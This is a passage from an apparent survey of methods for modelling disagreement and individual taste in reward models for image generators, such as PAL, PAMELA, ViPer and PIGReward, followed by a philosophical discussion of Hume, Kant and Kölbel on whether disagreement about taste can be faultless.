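Strict groups are a crude description of taste, since many people fall somewhere in between. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, allow for this with an older idea from psychology. Each person has an ideal point in a space of possible pictures, and prefers whichever picture is closer to it. Political scientists have long used such models too, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. PAL learns a few shared ideal points, called prototypes, and describes each rater as a mix of them:

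    rater's ideal point = w_1 × prototype 1 + ... + w_K × prototype K
    P(rater prefers A to B) = h(squared distance to B - squared distance to A)

The weights w are nonnegative and add up to one, and h turns the difference into a probability, usually with the same formula as Bradley–Terry. Suppose pictures lie on a line from muted (1) to vivid (3), with a prototype at each end. A rater with a weight of 0.7 on the muted prototype and 0.3 on the vivid one has an ideal point of 1.6. Her squared distance is 0.36 to the muted picture and 1.96 to the vivid one, so she chooses the muted picture 83% of the time.

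Training adjusts the space, the prototypes and everyone's weights together to minimise the total penalty over all votes. In a second version, the prototypes depend on the prompt, so the same rater can prefer muted portraits but vivid landscapes.

Ratings of art support the idea that people hold different positions on shared dimensions of taste. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) analyses how 553 people rated artworks from a collection of 11,723. The residual, which contains both private taste and error, made up 62% of the variance. But raters' preferences for abstract over figurative art correlated at 0.96 between two halves of the artworks, which is too consistent for error to explain.

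In one of two image tests of PAL, Chen and colleagues added colour filters to pictures from Pick-a-Pic and gave two groups of simulated users different favourite filters. PAL predicted 95.2% of the users' choices, compared with 75.4% for a model that assumed everyone had the same taste. This confirms that PAL can find groups with different tastes if they exist, but real groups are unlikely to be so distinct.

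PAL correctly predicted 70.0% of Pick-a-Pic users' real choices, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, on test pairs that neither model had seen in training. Modelling disagreement doesn't explain this improvement, because PAL beat PickScore even with a single prototype. Chen and colleagues say one prototype was enough because the data contain little disagreement, which they attribute to the strict instructions that raters follow. Multiple users judged each of 12,487 training pairs, and their votes conflicted on only 701. The test set had 1,453 such pairs, with no conflicts.

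That zero is suspicious, because at the training set's rate about 80 of the test pairs should have had conflicting votes. The way the pairs were recorded or selected probably removed the conflicts. Whatever the cause, the test set can't show whether PAL captures real differences between people who judge the same pair. More recent work keeps the idea of shared dimensions. *Personalize at Test Time*, for example, builds a personalised reward model by fitting each user's own weights on those dimensions.

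### Four ways to choose a picture

A developer who can predict how different people will react still has to decide which picture to produce. Suppose a generator can make three pictures for a prompt, one of them dreamlike. Of its users, 60% like vivid colour and 40% dislike it. In both groups, four-fifths of people give the dreamlike picture a 7 and one-fifth give it a 2.

| | Vivid | Dreamlike | Plain |
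|---|---|---|---|
| Average among fans of vivid colour (60%) | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Average among everyone else (40%) | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Average of all users | 6.6 | 6 | 5 |
| Average of the less satisfied group | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Rating that at least 90% of users reach | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Four reasonable rules give four different results:

- The highest average selects the vivid picture.
- The best result for the worst-off group selects the dreamlike one.
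- A cautious rule, which looks at the rating that at least 90% of users reach, selects the plain one.
- Sampling by group size shows each group's favourite as often as the group's share of users, so 60% of outputs are vivid and 40% are dreamlike.

Sampling gives the minority an average of 4.2, compared with 3 if every picture were vivid. The overall average falls from 6.6 to about 6.4, because fans of vivid colour now sometimes get the dreamlike picture. If the generator knew which group each user belonged to, the average would be 7.8.

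Chakraborty and colleagues chose the worst-off rule, which they take from egalitarian ideas in social choice theory. They tune a language model to maximise this quantity:

    lowest average reward of any group - penalty for leaving the original model

In one of their experiments, most raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A model tuned on a single pooled reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length, the failure the rule should prevent.

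Which picture the rule selects depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Suppose the groups in the example were people who like the dreamlike picture and people who don't. Those who don't would give the vivid picture an average of 6.6, the dreamlike one 2 and the plain one 5, and the rule would now select the vivid picture.

The rule also needs scores that are comparable across groups, but votes determine only the differences between scores within a group. Subtracting 4 from all the fans' scores would leave every predicted vote unchanged, but the rule would again switch to the vivid picture. *MPO* (2025) adds that, in practice, balancing competing objectives can make training unstable and fitting several reward models takes a lot of compute.

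Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious way to rank chatbot answers, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Their reward model, which predicts a distribution over a fixed list of scores, scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time. When they ranked answers by the lowest 1% of that distribution, this fell to 13%, and accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness stayed at 66%.

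Wang and colleagues are less cautious and subtract 0.4 standard deviations from the average. In the table, this gives 5.4 for the vivid picture, 5.2 for the dreamlike one and 5 for the plain one, so the vivid picture still scores highest. Subtracting a whole standard deviation gives 3.7, 4 and 5, so the plain picture scores highest.

Photographs that divide contest voters tend to be unconventional, so a rule that penalises pictures with widely spread ratings would favour conventional ones and could make a generator's outputs even more alike.

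### Does the predicted spread match real raters?

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from text:

| Source | What the model keeps | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Talebi and Milanfar (history) | Share of raters at each score | Photographs |
| Ma and colleagues | Average and spread | Generated images and photographs |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Average and spread, or probabilities of fixed scores | Artificial items, text |
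| Fang and colleagues | Average and spread | Simulated data, text |
| Wang and colleagues | A distribution of any shape | Text |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | One reward model per group | Text |
| Chen and colleagues | Each rater's mix of prototypes | Simulated data, text, generated images |

None of this work covers music. The variance-based image model that flags its own ranking errors has been adapted to video, and Zhai and colleagues worked only on video, but neither approach represents disagreement among raters.

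A test on images or text is most informative if it compares the predicted spread with many people's ratings of the same item. Talebi and Milanfar ran this test on photographs. Their best model's predicted averages correlated with the real ones at 0.64, but its predicted standard deviations correlated at only 0.23. Squaring these figures suggests that the model captured about 40% of the variation in averages and 5% of the variation in spread. Too few votes probably don't explain the gap, because with 200 votes, chance shifts a typical photograph's measured standard deviation by only about 0.07 points.

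HPSv3 is much newer, but its training data are less suited to learning about disagreement because Ma and colleagues filtered out many contested pairs. Guo and colleagues object that HPSv3 models general preference instead of individual variation, even though it includes a variance.

Wang and colleagues provide the best direct evidence. They tested their model on chatbot answers that several people had rated from 0 to 4, and measured how far the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 for their model and 1.03 for a baseline that always predicted the dataset's overall mix of ratings. For correctness, their model was also closer (0.85 against 1.02), but it did slightly worse than the baseline on two other measures.

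They also tested whether the model could recognise divided opinion. It predicted separate peaks for 63% of the answers whose helpfulness ratings included both low and high scores, but also for 38% of the answers on which raters differed by at most one point. Two predicted peaks therefore make real division more likely, but a developer would need more ratings to confirm it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that scores from ordinary reward models and language-model judges for text match human ratings much less well where raters disagree.

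The artwork ratings mentioned earlier would allow a better test for pictures. Each artwork has 24 ratings, and the typical rater judged 479 artworks, so researchers could check whether a model predicts both how much raters disagree about an artwork and which of them will like it.

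## Can a model learn one person's taste?

A developer needs a personalised reward model to predict which people will like a picture. Such a model can score the same picture differently for different people. Developers built the first ones before today's image generators existed, so that photo software could pick the pictures in an album that its owner would choose.

### A correction to the average

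Ren, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Personalized Image Aesthetics*, treated a person's taste as an offset from the average:

    predicted rating = predicted average rating + personal offset

Researchers collected five ratings for each of 40,000 photographs and trained a network to predict the average. A much smaller model then estimated how far one rater's score would differ from that average, using 20 features, ten for aesthetic qualities such as symmetry and vivid colour and ten for kinds of content. If the network predicts an average of 3.4 for a photograph of a lake, and one rater's past ratings suggest that she likes such landscapes 0.8 points more than other people do, her predicted rating is 4.2.

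The test used rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts photographs in the same order as the person does and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over 37 people, the predicted average alone reached 0.514. Adding ten ratings from each person raised this by only 0.006, and adding a hundred raised it by 0.039. A model that learned from a person's own hundred ratings, without the predicted average, reached only about 0.34. A hundred ratings were too few to teach it even the preferences nearly everyone shares.

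### Better for some people, worse for others

Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023), in *Correct for Whom?*, doubted that researchers could evaluate such models with a standard test set. They asked 165 people in the United States which of two photographs they enjoyed more. Participants could also answer that they liked both, liked neither or found the two too different to compare. Everyone judged the same 20 pairs, then another 80 that differed from person to person. Goree and colleagues fitted Ren's method to each person's answers on the 20 shared pairs and tested it on the other 80.

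Personalisation made no significant difference to average accuracy, which stayed near 43%. Guessing at random among the three options (the first picture, the second or no clear preference) would give about 33%. However, the standard deviation between people nearly doubled, from 6.5 to 12.9 percentage points, as the model became much better for some people and much worse for others.

Goree and colleagues also conclude that the average scores from an older dataset suit some people much better than others, because the accuracy of those scores ranged from 29% to 58% across people. This evidence is weaker, because with 80 test pairs per person, luck alone would produce a range of about 28% to 57% among 165 people with the same true accuracy. Luck can't explain the doubling, though, since the number of test pairs didn't change.

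Age, gender, race, education, first language, and the pictures' aesthetic qualities and content together explained only 2.3% of the inconsistency between people's ratings and the earlier average scores. People tended to agree with those scores more on pictures of bears and butterflies than on pictures of rifles and military uniforms. Most participants came from one university's mailing list, so the sample may have been too uniform to reveal demographic differences.

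One proposal is to give up benchmarks for personalised models and study particular groups of users instead. Goree, Domingo and Crandall (2025) did this with a phone camera app that takes photographs according to an aesthetic model's output. They recommend testing with people early, before deciding what the model should predict.

Benchmarks can also mislead when researchers pool all users' ratings. Suppose a strict rater gives most pictures about 2 and a generous one gives most about 4. If a model always predicts 2 for the first rater and 4 for the second, its predictions will correlate well with the pooled ratings, but it can't tell which pictures either rater prefers. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) therefore calculates accuracy separately for each user and averages the results.

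### How PAMELA represents a person

Maerten and colleagues calculate accuracy the same way for PAMELA, their dataset and reward model for generated pictures. The dataset has roughly 70,000 ratings of 5,077 pictures made by FLUX.2 and Nano Banana. About two-fifths of the pictures are art, and the rest are photographic. Fifteen people rated each picture, and each person rated about 365 pictures on average. Having people rate the same pictures makes their tastes easier to compare.

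The reward model takes in the picture, its prompt, a description of the picture's content and style, and the rater's demographic details. It also has a user embedding for each person, a list of numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit that person's ratings. One of these numbers might come to reflect a liking for dim light, though nobody assigns the numbers a meaning.

A newcomer has no embedding, so the method borrows one from similar users. She first rates 15 pictures. An image network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists, weighted by her ratings, becomes her profile. If she gave a dark forest a 5 and a sunny beach a 1, and nothing else, her profile would be five-sixths forest and one-sixth beach. The method then finds the five known users with the most similar profiles and mixes their embeddings:

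    weight of user n = exp(similarity_n / 0.1) / sum of exp(similarity / 0.1) over the chosen users
    newcomer's embedding = weight_1 × embedding_1 + ... + weight_5 × embedding_5

With three users instead of five, and similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the weights are 55%, 33% and 12%. If the users' numbers for dim light are 2, 0 and -1, the newcomer's is about 1 (2 × 0.55 - 1 × 0.12). The model will treat her as liking dim light about half as much as the first user does.

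Even a low rating pulls the profile towards the rated picture. Someone who gives 14 forests a 2 and one beach a 5 ends up with a profile that is 85% forest (28/33), even though she dislikes forests. The profile therefore partly reflects which pictures she happened to see.

### How well does it predict?

Maerten and colleagues tested the model on 27 people whose ratings it had not seen in training, apart from the 15 they supplied:

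| Reward model | Rank correlation with one person's ratings | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA | 0.451 | 66.3% |
| HPSv3 | 0.402 | 64.3% |
| ImageReward | 0.284 | 59.8% |
| LAION predictor | 0.152 | 51.1% |

The lead over HPSv3 depends heavily on the number of examples. With five pictures rated by each newcomer, PAMELA's correlation falls to 0.38 or 0.39, below HPSv3. With 20 or 25 pictures, it is between 0.41 and 0.42, a lead of only 0.01 to 0.02. More ratings from a person should not make predictions about her worse, so the peak at 15 pictures is probably due in part to chance, as the test included only 27 people.

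The lead may also have little to do with personalisation. Maerten and colleagues retrained the model without some of its inputs and averaged the rank correlations over their own dataset and two older ones, of photographs and artworks:

| Version | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.556 | 0.498 |
| Without demographic details | 0.573 | 0.490 |
| Without user embeddings | 0.508 | 0.532 |

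Newcomers got better predictions from the version with no user embeddings. Maerten and colleagues suspect that this version relies more on demographic details. But those details add only 0.008 for newcomers in the full model, so the borrowed embeddings may instead be mostly noise. In that case, PAMELA's lead over HPSv3 for newcomers may come mainly from its training data. Besides the two older datasets, that data includes about 50,000 ratings of recent pictures, collected in the same way as the test ratings.

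The evidence for personalisation is stronger for known users, who had supplied an average of about 320 training ratings each. For them, the embeddings raised the correlation from 0.508 to 0.556. In a harder test, which used only pairs on which people had made opposite choices, the model correctly predicted 61.4% of choices for known users and 55.2% for newcomers.

A reward model that gives everyone the same answer scores 50% on such pairs if one person took each side. It can score higher by siding with the majority where two people outvoted a third, so some of the newcomers' 55.2% may reflect average taste.

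No model could predict every opposite choice, because some come from slips. In the hypothetical study from the section on shared taste, even exact information about each person's stable taste would predict only 74% of these choices. If 74% were also the limit here, the model would have gone nearly half of the way from chance to that limit for known users, and about a fifth of the way for newcomers.

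### Do people prefer pictures tuned to them?

Maerten and colleagues tailor pictures to one user by changing the prompt and leaving the generator as it is. A language model writes 20 variations of the prompt, FLUX.2 generates a picture from each, and the reward model scores each picture for that user. The best prompt becomes the starting point for the next round, and the process runs for up to five rounds. Six users then compared pictures for 18 prompts without knowing how each picture was made. The last column of the table converts the Elo ratings into a win rate.

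| Picture | Elo rating | Wins against the untuned picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer with PAMELA | 1065 | 57% |
| Tuned to someone else with PAMELA | 1038 | 53% |
| Untuned | 1016 | |
| Tuned with HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Tuned with Q-Align, another general scorer | 922 | 37% |

The 27-point gap between the first two rows is the effect of personalisation, and it means a viewer would choose the picture tuned to her over one tuned to someone else about 54% of the time. A picture tuned to someone else still scores 22 points above the untuned picture, almost half of the 49-point improvement from tuning to the viewer herself.

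All six users came from the training set, so the study doesn't test new users, and six people are too few to estimate the effect in general. For the steering experiments, Maerten and colleagues picked users they knew scored pictures differently. If the six came from that group, the gap between two people picked at random would be smaller.

More strikingly, tuning prompts for higher HPSv3 or Q-Align scores produced pictures that these users rated lower than those made with no tuning. Maerten and colleagues describe the tuned pictures as generic and oversaturated, whereas tuning with PAMELA changed the lighting, camera angle and viewpoint.

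The researchers also ran the procedure twice for the same user to check whether the personal touches were accidents. For a prompt about plants on raw concrete walls, both runs for one user added a mystical forest, and both runs for another added a city street. This is good evidence that the reward model pushes consistently in one direction for each person. But adding a forest changes what the picture shows, not just its lighting or composition. Users only had to say which picture they preferred, so they may have rewarded attractive additions that someone with a particular picture in mind would not want.

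In another experiment, Maerten and colleagues averaged the embeddings of everyone in an age group and steered pictures towards that average. Pictures for younger groups had more saturated colours. The researchers conclude that general reward models favour saturation because they reflect the taste of the dominant groups among their raters. This is plausible for HPSv3, whose raters were mostly under 40. However, the published evidence is a set of example pictures, and demographic details contributed little to the predictions, which makes a large age effect less likely.

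### Asking people to explain themselves

A rating tells a model that someone likes a picture but not why. Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues (2024), in *ViPer*, asked 20 people to comment on 8 to 20 pictures in their own words. A vision-language model turned the comments into lists of liked and disliked attributes, such as "gloomy" or "vibrant colours". The generator works from a numerical version of the prompt, which ViPer shifts towards the liked attributes and away from the disliked ones:

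    new prompt = prompt + β × (liked attributes - disliked attributes)

The user sets the strength of personalisation, here called β, with a slider. At 0 the picture is generic, and at higher values, up to 1, it stays faithful to both the prompt and the user's preferences.

Each person then ranked eight pictures made from the same prompt, one of which was tuned to them. People ranked the picture tuned to them first 86.1% of the time when the other seven were generic, and 65.4% of the time when the other seven were tuned to other people. Chance would give 12.5%. If the seven pictures tuned to other people were equally appealing to the viewer, 65.4% corresponds to winning about 93% of head-to-head comparisons, far more than PAMELA's 54%.

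The difference probably has more to do with what the models changed than with their quality. ViPer could switch a picture from a naive painting to a dark, realistic one, while PAMELA mostly adjusted pictures within a style. ViPer's users had also just described what they liked, so they could recognise a picture that matched their words. Salehi and colleagues also mention efforts to avoid comparing people with similar preferences, and leaving out those comparisons would make the task easier.

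Language models can also interview people about their taste. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), 30 people saw ten predictions of how they would rank sets of nine pictures, and picked the three closest to their own taste. Five predictions came from humans and five from AI systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all the AI systems did better than the humans. People evidently also find it hard to predict someone's taste from a sample of her ratings.

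PIGReward, the system presented in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025), uses a vision-language model to write an explanation for each of a user's past choices. For a new pair of pictures, it uses these explanations to devise criteria that seem to matter to that user, scores both pictures on each criterion and adds up the scores.

PIGReward comes with a test set, PIGBench, in which 75 people each ranked between 5 and 15 sets of four pictures. PIGReward predicted 84.9% of choices, compared with 64.2% for GPT-4o with the same examples and 67.9% for the best general reward model. Its accuracy rose steadily as the number of examples from a user grew from one to eight.

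PIGBench is an unusually favourable test because the four pictures in each set differ in content as well as style, and the researchers removed sets that seemed unlikely to divide people. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 106 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward reached only 63.8%, compared with 61.5% for the untuned vision-language model it started from. This result is hard to compare with others because Lee, Heo and Lee report 51% for PickScore, a model trained on Pick-a-Pic choices that scored 68% in the PAL experiment described earlier. Their test pairs or their way of running PickScore must have been quite different.

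### A generator that takes the user as an input

Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, build the user into the generator. A vision-language model processes four of a person's past choices, and its internal numbers become a description of her. Extra layers feed this description into Stable Cascade, an open generator. DPO then trains these layers on Pick-a-Pic, with a version of the earlier target in which the reward depends on the user u:

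    new probability of x for u = old probability of x × exp(R(x, u)/β) / Z(u)

One generator can then serve different tastes, whereas Krea's approach of tuning to a single taste would need a separate generator for each. Dang and colleagues compared a shared generator with generators tuned to one score alone, using three automatic scores as simulated users: CLIP, an aesthetic scorer and HPSv2. The single-score generators set the upper limit for each score. The shared generator achieved 70% of the possible gain on CLIP, 54% on the aesthetic scorer and 77% on HPSv2. Ordinary DPO, which has no information about the user, achieved 52%, 12% and 44%.

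For real users, GPT-4o judged the pictures and chose the personalised ones over Stable Cascade's 76% of the time. Some of that advantage may come from preference tuning in general, since Stable Cascade had not received the same training.

Dang and colleagues also showed that the user descriptions are distinctive. Given a description, a classifier included the right person among its top 16 guesses out of 300 about 90% of the time. However, the descriptions draw on prompts that Pick-a-Pic's users wrote themselves, so the classifier may have recognised people by the subjects they ask for, such as dragons, rather than by their taste in images.

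*PIPE* (2026) replaces the vision-language model with a much simpler method, which describes each user as a mixture of a few base types, as PAL does, and calculates the mixture from the user's pairwise preferences. Its pictures won 63.2% of comparisons against Dang and colleagues' method and 66.2% against an untuned generator.

### Fitting the weights afterwards

*Personalize at Test Time* trains neither a generator nor an adapter for the user. It scores every picture on 50 dimensions, condensed from the roughly 500 attributes in ViPer's list, and gives each person her own weight on each dimension:

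    reward for user u = w_1 × score_1 + ... + w_50 × score_50
    each weight w = weight for everyone + deviation for user u

Suppose the weights shared by all users are 1 for vivid colour and 0.2 for darkness. Picture A scores 1 for vividness and 0 for darkness, and picture B scores 0 and 1. Their rewards are 1 and 0.2, so by the Bradley–Terry formula a typical user picks A 69% of the time. If one user's deviations from the shared weights are -1.5 and +0.8, her weights are -0.5 and 1, and she picks B 82% of the time. Training penalises large deviations, which keeps the weights of someone with few recorded choices close to the shared ones.

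The method's accuracy of about 90% comes from five synthetic users. Each always chose the picture with the higher weighted sum of five automatic scores, and the model had to recover the weights from 100 choices. These users never made mistakes, and their tastes had exactly the form the model assumes, so the figure is a check that the fitting works.

For the 631 real Pick-a-Pic users, accuracy was 77.1% with personal weights and 69.5% when everyone shared the same weights. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 points in every group, including people with only 11 to 20 recorded choices. This is the largest test of personalisation on real people's choices in this section.

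The measured gain from personal weights may still be somewhat inflated. Pick-a-Pic's interface kept the winning picture on the screen for the next comparison. If the random split between training and test pairs didn't keep each prompt's pictures together, the same winner could appear in both sets, which would help a model with personal weights more than one without them.

To produce a picture, the method repeatedly adjusts the generator's random starting noise to raise the user's reward. No users judged the pictures, but GPT-5.5 judged that they suited the user better than untuned pictures 63.0% of the time. In the same test, a reproduction of Dang and colleagues' method won 58.5% of the time, and adding a written description of the user's taste to the prompt won 55.7%. Adding the description, the simplest method, achieved a little under half of the best method's advantage over 50%. General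 quality scores hardly changed, which suggests that the improvement came from matching the user's taste.

### What holds accuracy down

Small samples are a problem for all these methods. Suppose a user choosing between a dark picture and a bright one picks the dark one 60% of the time. After 15 choices, there is a 21% chance that she has picked the bright picture more often, so a model would learn the opposite of her taste. After 100 choices, the chance is about 2%. A few written comments may be more informative than the same number of ratings, because a model has less to infer when a person writes "I hate warm colours".

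The methods above work on still pictures, and examples take longer to collect for other media. Rating 15 pictures takes a minute or two, but listening to 15 three-minute songs takes 45 minutes. Music streaming services avoid this by learning from what people play. But much of their success depends on other listeners having played the same songs, and nobody has heard a newly generated one. Ren and colleagues point out that standard recommendation methods also can't handle photographs that no one has rated. A model for generated songs would have to predict a listener's reaction from the sound itself.

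Pairs that a rater scored almost alike also lower every model's measured accuracy. Leaving out these near-ties raised PAMELA's accuracy a good deal and HPSv3's almost as much, so they explain why accuracy is low but not why personalisation adds so little.

A questionnaire about age and nationality can't replace examples of what a person likes. The contribution of 0.008 in PAMELA and the 2.3% that Goree and colleagues found fit the earlier evidence that most of the variation in private taste is within demographic groups.

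Simulated users and AI judges make the published results look better than they may be in practice. ViPer offers a rare direct comparison, because Salehi and colleagues trained a model to stand in for users and gave it the same task as real ones. When the alternatives were generic pictures, the model picked the picture tuned to the user 86.7% of the time, and real users did so 86.1% of the time. When the alternatives were tuned to other people, so that the task depended on telling one person's taste from another's, the model picked the user's own picture 71.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the users themselves.

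A person's preferences can change from one picture to the next. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, object that stored profiles rely on preferences staying fixed. Their system starts from one reference picture the user likes at that moment, extracts keywords about its style, mood and theme, and lets the user correct the result over several rounds.

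Underlying taste seems more stable than this objection suggests. The women in Vienna who rated abstract paintings twice, a week apart, gave similar ratings each time, with a correlation of 0.71. But they were answering the same question about the same pictures. Someone who loves muted photographs may still want a loud poster for a children's party, and a model that averages the two preferences would not suit either occasion well.

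### Taste profiles in products

Krea is releasing *K2 Studio*, a workspace for its Krea 2 generator, as a beta. It lets users store such preferences in a "taste profile", which combines short style tags, liked and disliked pictures, longer comments, reference images and moodboards (collections of pictures with a common look). Users can switch tags on and off, and a "More" button uses one picture as a loose guide for the next ones.

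A designer can keep a separate taste profile for each client, and a team can share one so that everybody's pictures match, whereas a user embedding describes one person. When the context changes, the user can choose another profile, and she can read and edit most of what it contains. A profile built from past likes might narrow what she sees. But she sees several pictures at a time and can reject any of them, so a wrong guess takes only another click to correct. The product can therefore be useful even if it predicts her taste only slightly better than the average rating would.

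## Is disagreement about taste different in kind from disagreement about values?

A pair of examples can't settle whether disagreement about taste differs in kind from disagreement about values. Someone who thinks it fine to rob a bank to pay for a holiday seems to have made a mistake, while someone who prefers muted photographs to vivid ones doesn't, which suggests that values can be right or wrong and taste is a matter of preference. But people also argue for hours about films, and many agree to differ about euthanasia.

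Taste is puzzling even without the comparison to morality, because people argue about it despite the proverb that there is no disputing it. IAI's *Beauty beyond the subjective and objective* points out that people read reviews before choosing a film and give reasons when they argue about the best novelist in Spanish. They also say things like "I love this film, but it's terrible", which would be a contradiction if "it's terrible" meant only "I don't like it".

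Measurements of taste can't settle whether some paintings are better than others. The women in Vienna barely agreed about abstract paintings, but some of those paintings could still be better than others.

### Hume's good judges

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), accepts that beauty exists in people's minds and not in objects, but denies that all tastes are equal. He compares ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with John Milton to claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

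Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics. A good critic has sound sense, notices fine detail, has practice with the art form and has compared many works. She also sets prejudice aside, partly by judging each work from the viewpoint of its intended audience.

Hume illustrates the ability to notice fine detail with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men praise a barrel of wine, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key proves that the two men tasted something the others missed, but not that a hint of leather makes wine worse. A sceptic can therefore grant that critics notice more and still ask why their preferences should count for more.

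Part of Hume's answer is that some works last. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still did so in Paris and London two thousand years later. If taste follows social class, as Bourdieu argued, such lasting fame may depend partly on which class ran the schools.

Hume doesn't expect good critics to agree about everything, because their tastes vary with temperament, age and the customs of their country or period. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and thinks no standard can decide between them. He thinks a critic goes wrong only by condemning every style except her favourite.

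In 2002 the philosopher Jerrold Levinson called the sceptic's question the real problem with this standard: why should someone who is happy with what she enjoys care what ideal critics enjoy? Levinson answers that people who can fully appreciate the masterpieces that have lasted can have more rewarding experiences. If they prefer one work to another, the preferred work could probably give her more too, once she learned to appreciate it.

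This gives her a reason to follow critics only if she could come to share their enjoyment. Years of training might lead her to enjoy string quartets more and pop songs less, so she might not gain enjoyment overall. Hume's own account also allows that her temperament might suit other works.

### Kant's demand for agreement

Immanuel Kant, in his *Critique of Judgment* (1790), separates the beautiful from the agreeable. Someone who likes a sweet wine should be content to say that it is agreeable to her, but someone who calls a rose beautiful speaks for everyone. *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019) quotes Kant as writing that a person who calls something beautiful "demands the same delight from others". She is claiming that they ought to agree, not predicting that they will.

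Kant also denies that anyone can prove a thing beautiful, whether by a rule that every painting with a certain feature is beautiful or by a majority vote. Each person has to feel the pleasure herself. Like a factual claim, a judgement of beauty therefore applies to everybody, even though it rests on a feeling, as a report of liking does.

Kant thinks a feeling can support the demand that others agree because the pleasure we take in beauty comes from the free play of imagination and understanding, abilities that all people share. This pleasure doesn't depend on wanting or owning the object. He reasons that whatever pleases a person who has set her private interests aside should please anyone.

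Kant's argument is weakest in its step from shared abilities to shared pleasure. Two people may understand a chess position equally well, yet only one may enjoy it. When people disagree about beauty, Kant can suppose that one has mistaken a personal attraction for beauty, but he offers no independent test to tell which one.

### Must one side be wrong?

More recent philosophers have asked whether a disagreement about taste can be faultless, meaning that neither side has made a mistake. Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), uses the example of Olivia, who believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity, who believes that he isn't. Both know the two painters' work well and have thought about it carefully. It seems that neither needs to change her mind. Yet a short argument appears to prove that one of them is wrong:

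    1. Olivia believes that Matisse is better, and Felicity believes that he is not.
    2. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue.
    3. If Matisse is not better, Olivia believes something untrue.
    4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
    5. Matisse either is better or is not.
    Therefore, Olivia or Felicity has made a mistake.

The same argument works for a dispute about the number of chairs in a room, where the conclusion is welcome. Philosophers who find it less welcome for painters have to reject a premise or explain why the disagreement only seems faultless. The main views answer two questions differently:

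| View | Do Olivia and Felicity disagree? | Has one of them made a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | Yes |
| Contextualism | No | No |
| Relativism | Yes | No |

A realist accepts the conclusion that one of the women is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this doesn't explain why people investigate a dispute about how many people are in a room but not a dispute about whether sardines are tasty. A milder realist, following Crispin Wright's early work, adds that neither woman has reasoned badly or overlooked evidence, which explains why nobody blames either of them. But it is then hard to see how one of them came to a false belief.

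Contextualists reject premise 1. On their view, Olivia's claim means something like "my standard of taste ranks Matisse higher", and Felicity's means that her own standard doesn't. Both can be true, just as one person can truly say "I'm hungry" while another truly says "I'm not".

Kölbel replies with an example in which he changes his mind about a painter. Suppose he believes on Monday both that Matisse is better and that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday, after looking at more paintings, he thinks the first belief was false and the second was true, since he did prefer Matisse on Monday. He couldn't say that if the two beliefs had the same content. Contextualists can refer to the standards of a group or of experts instead, but Kölbel thinks every version has a similar problem.

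His own solution is relativism, which changes premise 4 so that it is a mistake to believe something untrue from one's own perspective. People can have different perspectives on taste, so Olivia and Felicity disagree about the same claim, which is true from Olivia's perspective and false from Felicity's. He compares this with the view that "it is raining" is a single claim that is true at some times and false at others.

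John MacFarlane develops relativism further by making the truth of a taste claim depend on the standard of whoever is assessing it. Suppose a child says that fish fingers are tasty and grows up to dislike them. A contextualist would say her old claim is still true, because it was about her taste as a child. MacFarlane would say she should now take it back, because it is false by her adult standard.

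Expressivists hold that "Matisse is better" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. Kölbel thinks this fails as a reply to the argument. If such statements can't contradict each other, Olivia and Felicity don't disagree, and if they can, he can restate the argument without the word "true".

According to *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, philosophers have used cases like these as evidence both for and against contextualism, relativism and realism. The cases may therefore be a poor way to choose a theory.

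### Does the argument carry over to morality?

The argument doesn't depend on the subject being art, and Kölbel lists moral value among the topics on which faultless disagreement might be possible. But a relativist about taste doesn't have to be a relativist about morality. They can hold that people have different perspectives on sardines but share one perspective on theft, so that a dispute about theft always involves a mistake.

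One reason for drawing the line there is that a belief about taste concerns the believer, while a belief about slavery concerns other people. Someone who finds sardines tasty normally has some motivation to eat them, and whether that motivation makes sense depends on her own constitution, so it would be absurd to require everyone to agree. Olivia can hang a Matisse at home while Felicity hangs a Picasso, but a slave owner who acts on his view does what an abolitionist thinks nobody may do, and the enslaved person has to live with the result.

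Another reason comes from Huw Price's view, discussed by Kölbel, that people bother to argue because they assume one side must be wrong, and that arguing lets them share evidence and catch errors. People lose little by giving up this assumption about whether sardines taste good, but they could lose a good deal by giving it up about punishment or war, because they need common rules and may not have found the best ones.

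David Enoch offers a test based on a joke. A child says she is glad she hates spinach, because if she liked it she would eat it, and it's disgusting. The joke works because spinach wouldn't be disgusting to her if she liked it. But an adult who says she is glad she didn't grow up in a slave-owning family, because she might have approved of slavery, isn't joking. She thinks slavery would have been wrong even if she had approved of it.

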